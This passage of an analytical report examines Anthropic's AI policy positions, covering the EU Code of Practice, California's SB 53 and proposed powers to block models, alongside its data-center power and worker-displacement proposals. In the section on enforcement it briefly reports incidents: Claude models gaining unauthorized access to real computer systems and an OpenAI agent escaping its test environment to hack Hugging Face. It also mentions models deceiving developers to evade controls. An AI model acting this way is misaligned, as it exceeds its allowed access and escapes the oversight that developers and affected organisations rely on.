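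The Code also requires more than disclosure. Before release, a developer must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable under criteria it has set out and justified. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier of risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, independent evaluators must assess the model too, unless it is as safe as one already shown to be acceptable or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort.

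Anthropic announced on July 21, 2025 that it intended to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It said that the Code served transparency, safety and accountability, built on Anthropic's own safety policy, and was flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The AI Act binds developers of advanced models whether or not they sign, and the Commission says that signing reduces paperwork and gives more legal certainty. Anthropic therefore had less to lose by signing than it might appear, and its signature is weak evidence that it wanted European-style rules elsewhere.

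Most of Anthropic's large competitors also signed the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed despite warning that the Code and the AI Act could slow AI development in Europe.

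The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand documents, test models, order safeguards, fine companies and have a model withdrawn from the market, but it prefers to start with technical talks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

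Anthropic soon received one of these requests. It had disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office wrote to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Still, a regulator that can ask follow-up questions has an advantage over the public, which has only what a company publishes.

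Even the EU AI Office relies on the companies' own judgments. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still partly decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants them to disclose these as choices, using a public taxonomy, but would not require them to choose in any particular way.

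### SB 53 and Anthropic's endorsement

SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's July framework than the other texts are. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and review it every year. They must also give the state a summary, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* records that OpenAI and Meta noted good points in the bill without endorsing it, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to it.

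By then the legislature had weakened the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, the figure Anthropic had used as an example, to $500 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1 million (0.01%) under the bill and $300 million (3%) in the EU.

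The committee also noted that the narrower bill covered fewer incidents. A developer must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control if someone is hurt, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Unauthorized access to three organizations would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived Anthropic or someone had been hurt, so California's law may not have required Anthropic to report what it disclosed in July 2026.

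In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the plan that SB 53 requires. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

### Weak plans and later changes

Anthropic gave two main reasons for preferring disclosure to safety standards. Evaluation methods go out of date within months, so a test written into law could soon measure the wrong thing. Disclosure would also give lawmakers evidence about whether they needed stricter rules. The first reason is a good argument against naming particular tests in a statute, but it does not rule out all standards. The EU Code, for example, requires a plan that is at least state of the art, a standard that changes as the field advances.

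Critics reply that a company can satisfy a disclosure law with a weak plan. The texts support this. Anthropic's July outline would require developers to address "unreasonable" risks but does not define which risks are unreasonable. The California committee wrote that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little, because they can be penalized for breaking their own plans. Public embarrassment encourages stronger plans, but only if outsiders read the plans and can judge their quality.

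A company can also weaken a plan later. The July framework would require developers only to describe how they make changes. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. EU signatories must keep a log of what they changed and why, and the revised plan must still be state of the art.

Anthropic's own record shows why this matters. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the policy's third tier of safeguards, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later, the company released its first model under that tier. It called the change a clarification based on a better understanding of the threats.

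A larger revision came in February 2026. The original policy had committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In the third version, Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment, arguing that a company that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful developers. It also introduced regular public risk reports.

Anthropic announced and explained both changes, which is all that SB 53 would have required if the policy had been its legal plan. The company had argued in December that the law would stop developers from abandoning commitments "quietly", which is accurate, but developers can still abandon them openly. The Responsible Scaling Policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic says that it may go beyond what the law requires. California can penalize Anthropic for breaking its legal plan, but any promises that go beyond the law are outside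 that plan. A materially misleading statement about those promises could still be illegal.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents thought the rules served Anthropic's own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, usually against competitors. Sacks also mainly blamed Anthropic for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting startups.

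Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense.

Amodei has the better argument on startups. Most of them build on other companies' models, a practice that none of the four texts regulates, and most of SB 53 does not apply even to the smaller frontier developers. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role in California. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which followed the recommendations of a working group convened by the governor. A disclosure law also would not have put Anthropic's main competitors at much of a disadvantage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an AI evaluation nonprofit, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind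 and Meta.

A milder version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Anthropic described its proposed Secure Development Framework as similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law would have required little that it did not already do. A company that helps write modest rules may also head off tougher ones. If Anthropic was trying to do that in 2025, it stopped within a year.

### From disclosure to blocking models

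The June 2026 framework says that "transparency alone is not sufficient". Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reported that Amodei's accompanying essay attributed the change to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Disclosure had thus supplied evidence for stricter rules, much as Anthropic had predicted, but the danger came from offensive hacking, which the July 2025 framework had left out.

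The new framework focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Within six months of the law's passage, each large developer would have to engage an independent evaluator and give it access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review and say where it disagreed with the company. In March 2025 Anthropic wanted the government to build its own testing capacity before testing became compulsory. It now proposes that private evaluators do the work until the government can.

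Anthropic offered options for blocking models instead of a recommendation. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, used an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

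Lawmakers could limit these powers by making the agency go to court, requiring it to treat similar models equally, or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The last limit could leave the system weak, because a lenient evaluator might clear a dangerous model and the agency could overrule the finding only if it could fault the evaluator's independence, qualifications or access. Anthropic recognized that companies might seek out lenient evaluators and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but it did not make this a requirement.

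The definition of a reportable incident also stayed close to California's. It would add the theft of model weights even when nobody is hurt, but it would probably still not cover incidents like the three Anthropic disclosed a month later. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that by September Amodei was arguing for a pause in frontier development so that safety research could catch up.

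Anthropic also hardened its position on state laws. In June 2026, when the White House was pushing to block state AI laws, Anthropic said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals. It also said that any override should cover only the specific matters that the federal law regulates, and that complying with that law should not protect a company from claims under state law.

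States have continued to pass laws. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped the same requirement a year earlier.

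Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the top rate, penalties for a continuing violation would exceed California's maximum by the fifth day.

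## Electricity for data centers and support for displaced workers

Anthropic's other proposals in 2025 were about the American economy. The company wanted the United States to build AI infrastructure quickly and share the gains from AI widely. These aims are connected because the data centers would run the systems that Anthropic expected to displace workers, and governments might one day tax the output of those systems to support those workers.

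### The 50-gigawatt estimate

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts (GW) of electric capacity by 2028. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The estimate was based partly on outside forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted that AI hardware would need 56 GW in the United States in 2028. The RAND Corporation had predicted 117 GW for AI worldwide, and the United States accounted for almost half of the world's data-center power use.

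Anthropic also gave figures for building up the total from individual training runs:

1. Training one frontier model would take a 5 GW data center in 2028.
2. A "handful" of American companies would each need about that much. Four companies would need 20 GW and five would need 25 GW.
3. Inference would need at least as much power as training, which brings the total to between 40 and 50 GW, or more.

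The second step is the weakest because it assumes every leading developer will devote 5 GW to a single training run at about the same time. Forecasts in this field also change quickly. In 2023, a leading forecast put AI's global power needs in 2028 at 14 to 19 GW.

Anthropic kept the figure of 50 GW but changed what it measured and the date. Its March target was 50 GW of additional capacity by 2027. In July it estimated 50 GW in total, including existing capacity, by 2028. By February 2026 it expected the sector to need at least 50 GW "over the next several years". Anthropic also pushed back its forecast for a single training run. In March it expected one to need 5 GW by 2027, but in July it expected 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028.

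Anthropic's July forecast of the power one training run would need looks about right for 2027 so far, but too high for 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site operating in November was in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses with Amazon. It had about 1.04 gigawatts (GW) of computing hardware, or around 1.2 GW with cooling and other overheads. The Colossus 2 site should reach about 1.5 GW of hardware in 2027, or roughly 2.1 GW with overheads. The largest site planned for 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would draw about 2.7 GW with overheads. That is little more than half of what Anthropic expected one training run to need, though developers could link several sites for one run.

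The national total is easier to believe. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), Anthropic alone had contracted for 15 GW of compute by October 2026 but had tied less than 10 GW of that to particular sites.

### Three delays and the federal way around them

A frontier data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a site due to open in 2028 needed most of its approvals by 2026. Anthropic identified three regulatory delays:

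- Permits: developers need land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities. State and local zoning can take years and is among the most common reasons that energy projects fail.
- Transmission: state commissions must approve new power lines, which have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. The country built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.
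- Grid connection: utilities typically take four to six years to connect a new power plant. Anthropic wanted them to take two or three for large AI training sites.

Most of the remedies would move decisions from states and localities to the federal government. The Defense and Energy Departments would lease land for data centers near other federal land suited to solar or geothermal plants. Developers on this leased land need a federal environmental review but no state or local zoning permits. The government could study the general effects of data centers before anyone chose a site, then reuse the study for each project.

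The Energy Department can also form partnerships with private companies that build power lines, which lets it approve a line in place of state regulators. Anthropic suggested limiting this to lines of several dozen miles. It also wanted utilities to connect customers to the grid faster if they agreed to use less power at peak times. As a last resort, the president could order connections under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defense needs first in civilian markets. According to Anthropic, the executive branch could make the buildout possible without new powers from Congress.

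Faster approvals would still leave a shortage of equipment. In July 2025, American manufacturers took about three years to deliver transformers and circuit breakers. Some were reluctant to expand because demand from AI might fade. Anthropic proposed that the government guarantee loans, and that it buy equipment whenever prices fell below a set level. Both measures would shift some of that risk to taxpayers.

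### Local control, household bills and gas

The federal route is fast largely because it removes nearby communities' power to refuse a project, though residents can still comment on a federal environmental review. Anthropic also wanted to exempt some kinds of project from further review. It acknowledged that parts of its plan had political drawbacks and recommended choosing sites where projects would do little harm to neighbors.

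Political opposition to data centers has since grown. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that New York senators had introduced a bill to temporarily halt new data-center permits. By July the opposition had become bipartisan, according to the Associated Press article *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026).

Higher household bills are one of the main complaints about data centers. Data centers can raise bills because they need new lines and substations, whose cost utilities spread over all customers, and because they compete for a limited supply of power. Boak cites an estimate by the consultancy ICF that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. Willison, in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, quotes a Bloomberg finding that wholesale power near data centers costs up to 267% more than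 it did five years earlier, though wholesale power is only part of a household's bill.

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause. It would pay for all the grid upgrades they need and try to bring enough new generation online to match their demand. Until that generation was running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate the data centers' effect on prices and cover it. This last promise is the hardest to check because it requires estimating what prices would have been without the data centers, and Anthropic announced no method for that.

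The promise also directly covers only data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. For space it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was exploring ways to address the effects. Leasing is central to its business. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Many of these leases may be for new buildings that the promise covers, so its reach depends on how Anthropic classifies them.

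OpenAI and Microsoft had made pledges similar to Anthropic's, and the White House announced a voluntary pledge with leading technology companies in March. In July it expanded the pledge to nearly 200 more utilities, developers and governors. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that Congress advanced its own measures the same week to protect customers from data centers' grid costs. A law would be more reliable than any of the pledges because a company could not withdraw from it.

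Protecting households from higher prices does not reduce emissions from generating the electricity. Anthropic's 2025 report suggested that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical power sources for training sites over the next few years, but Better Data Center Project estimates that the company's contracted American sites will get about 87% of their power from gas and 11% from coal in 2028. It found that Anthropic had made direct commitments to renewable energy in Norway and Canada but none in the United States. Its middle estimate of the resulting emissions is 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, slightly more than all of California's power plants emitted in 2024.

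These shares depend on the group's assumption that existing wind and solar farms would have run anyway, so fossil plants meet any new demand on the grid. That is reasonable for a customer who has not paid for new renewable plants, but averaging over all the power on the grid would give a lower fossil share. Anthropic's own purchases are consistent with the estimate, though. It recently bought commitments for 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion. It also disclosed in its October prospectus that some planned data centers will have their own gas plants, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). A gas plant on site avoids the wait for a grid connection and puts less pressure on neighbors' bills, so the promise to bring new power online may encourage the use of gas.

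### Measuring the effects on jobs

Anthropic's first proposals on work, in March 2025, were mostly about collecting data. Anthropic wanted the American Time Use Survey to ask how people use AI at work and at home, and the Annual Business Survey to ask businesses which tasks they use it for. It also asked the White House to have agencies study how AI could change the tax base. If income shifts from wages to profits, a government that relies heavily on taxing wages will collect less.

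Amodei was much more specific in May, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

A year later, overall unemployment had barely changed. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) gives the latest rate in June 2026 as 4.3%, compared with 4.2% in May 2025. The evidence on young workers fits the warning better. Anthropic (2026) cites research, including some of its own, that found weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

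Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) finds no consensus among researchers on AI's effects on jobs so far, partly because other economic forces are hard to separate out. Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026 and cited its shift to AI, but critics suspect some technology companies of blaming AI for layoffs that resulted from earlier over-hiring. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it could still prove right.

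In mid-2025, Anthropic also started the Economic Futures Program, which offered grants of up to $50,000 for studies of AI's economic effects, published data on how people use Claude, and held meetings in Washington and London where researchers presented policy ideas.

### The nine ideas of October 2025

*Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), an October 14 post by Anthropic, included many of those ideas and sorted nine proposals by how severe the disruption might be. Anthropic wrote that the proposals were not necessarily its own positions. The clearest exception was faster permits for data centers and power plants, which Anthropic had long advocated and would profit from.

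The post's proposals for almost any scenario included a training grant designed by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank. The government would pay employers $10,000 a year for creating formal trainee positions, using money that now subsidizes higher education. The grant has an advantage over general retraining courses because employers know which skills they need. But some employers would collect it for people they would have trained anyway, and colleges would lose funding.

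For moderate disruption, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning proposed adjustment assistance for workers displaced by automation. They modeled it on the federal program for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade and suggested starting at that program's level of about $700 million a year. At $10,000 per person, that would support 70,000 people. In a US labor force of about 170 million, a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment would put about 1.7 million more people out of work. The program could help about 4% of them, and helping all of them would cost $17 billion.

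Mittal and Manning intended the budget to start at $700 million and grow with displacement. Deciding who qualifies may be harder than finding the money. An office would have to determine whether AI caused a person's job loss, and economists cannot yet do this reliably even for whole industries.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggested studying taxes on AI itself. In their view, while people remain the main consumers in the economy, a tax on the tokens sold to them (the small units of text that models process and produce) could raise money even if wages shrink as a share of income. If AI systems come to use much of the economy's output themselves, for example to build more AI, a tax on human customers would miss most of the activity, and a tax on compute and other hardware might work better. The hardware tax would discourage investment, but it could be one of the few ways left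 to collect revenue. Anthropic said that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own profits.

The ideas for the most severe disruption included sovereign wealth funds, through which a government would buy stakes in AI companies or infrastructure and distribute the returns. Citizens would then gain if profits replaced wages. But the fund would have to buy before most of the growth happened, and it would lose money if investors had overvalued the industry. Owning AI shares would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies lightly.

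### The June 2026 framework

Anthropic had previously listed other people's ideas. In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, it made recommendations, which it tied mainly to the unemployment rate.

| Disruption | Ideas in October 2025 | Framework of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (about 5% unemployment in 2026 version) | Training grants, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, faster permits | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, easier licensing, tax credits for keeping workers, training grants |
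| Moderate (about 10%) | Adjustment assistance, token or compute taxes | Longer unemployment insurance, aid for the worst-hit industries, payments for basic needs |
| Severe (above historical peaks) | Sovereign wealth funds, value-added tax, business wealth tax | Lasting income support and more public spending on care and education, with new taxes and basic income as possibilities |

For the mildest scenario, Anthropic mainly recommended extending the investment accounts that the federal government opens for children at birth to young workers and eventually to all working-age adults, who could draw on them for retraining or relocation. It conceded that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

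Anthropic also wanted the accounts, which are currently limited to index funds, to hold shares in AI companies. It made this proposal while preparing to sell its own shares to the public. Anthropic did not specify whether AI companies would donate the shares, which would cost them money, or the accounts would have to buy them, which would bring the companies millions of new investors.

Extended benefits would start automatically in every state once unemployment reached about 10%, without a vote in Congress. Anthropic, which sells technology that can replace workers, said it would also support rules and incentives to slow that replacement, as long as these applied to every company. The unemployment rate could be slow to reach 10%, though, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Anthropic also advised governments to watch wages and labor force participation, but set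 no thresholds for them.

In October, Anthropic listed token and compute taxes as an option for moderate disruption. In June, it listed them only as candidates for the most severe scenario, in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, alongside higher capital gains taxes and broad consumption taxes. Anthropic did not say which peaks it meant. The unemployment rate reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario, though it was willing to pay its fair share.

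The headline of Huamani's article, that Anthropic proposed to tax itself, therefore overstates the framework. It fits Amodei's accompanying essay somewhat better, since he wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. Neither he nor the company proposed a rate. Anthropic committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

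Brookings credited Anthropic with being the first leading AI developer to publish an economic framework, but called the remedies in an earlier essay by Amodei "only a sketch". It also objected that many proposals in the wider debate would replace income or spread wealth without giving people access to good work. It wanted more attention to measures that keep people employed over the next decade or two, such as training more nurses and skilled tradespeople. The same objection partly applies to Anthropic's framework. The company wrote that it focused mainly on financial support because providing it is easier than finding people work. It proposed large public investment in jobs such as care and teaching only for the most severe scenario, although the United States is already short of workers in both.
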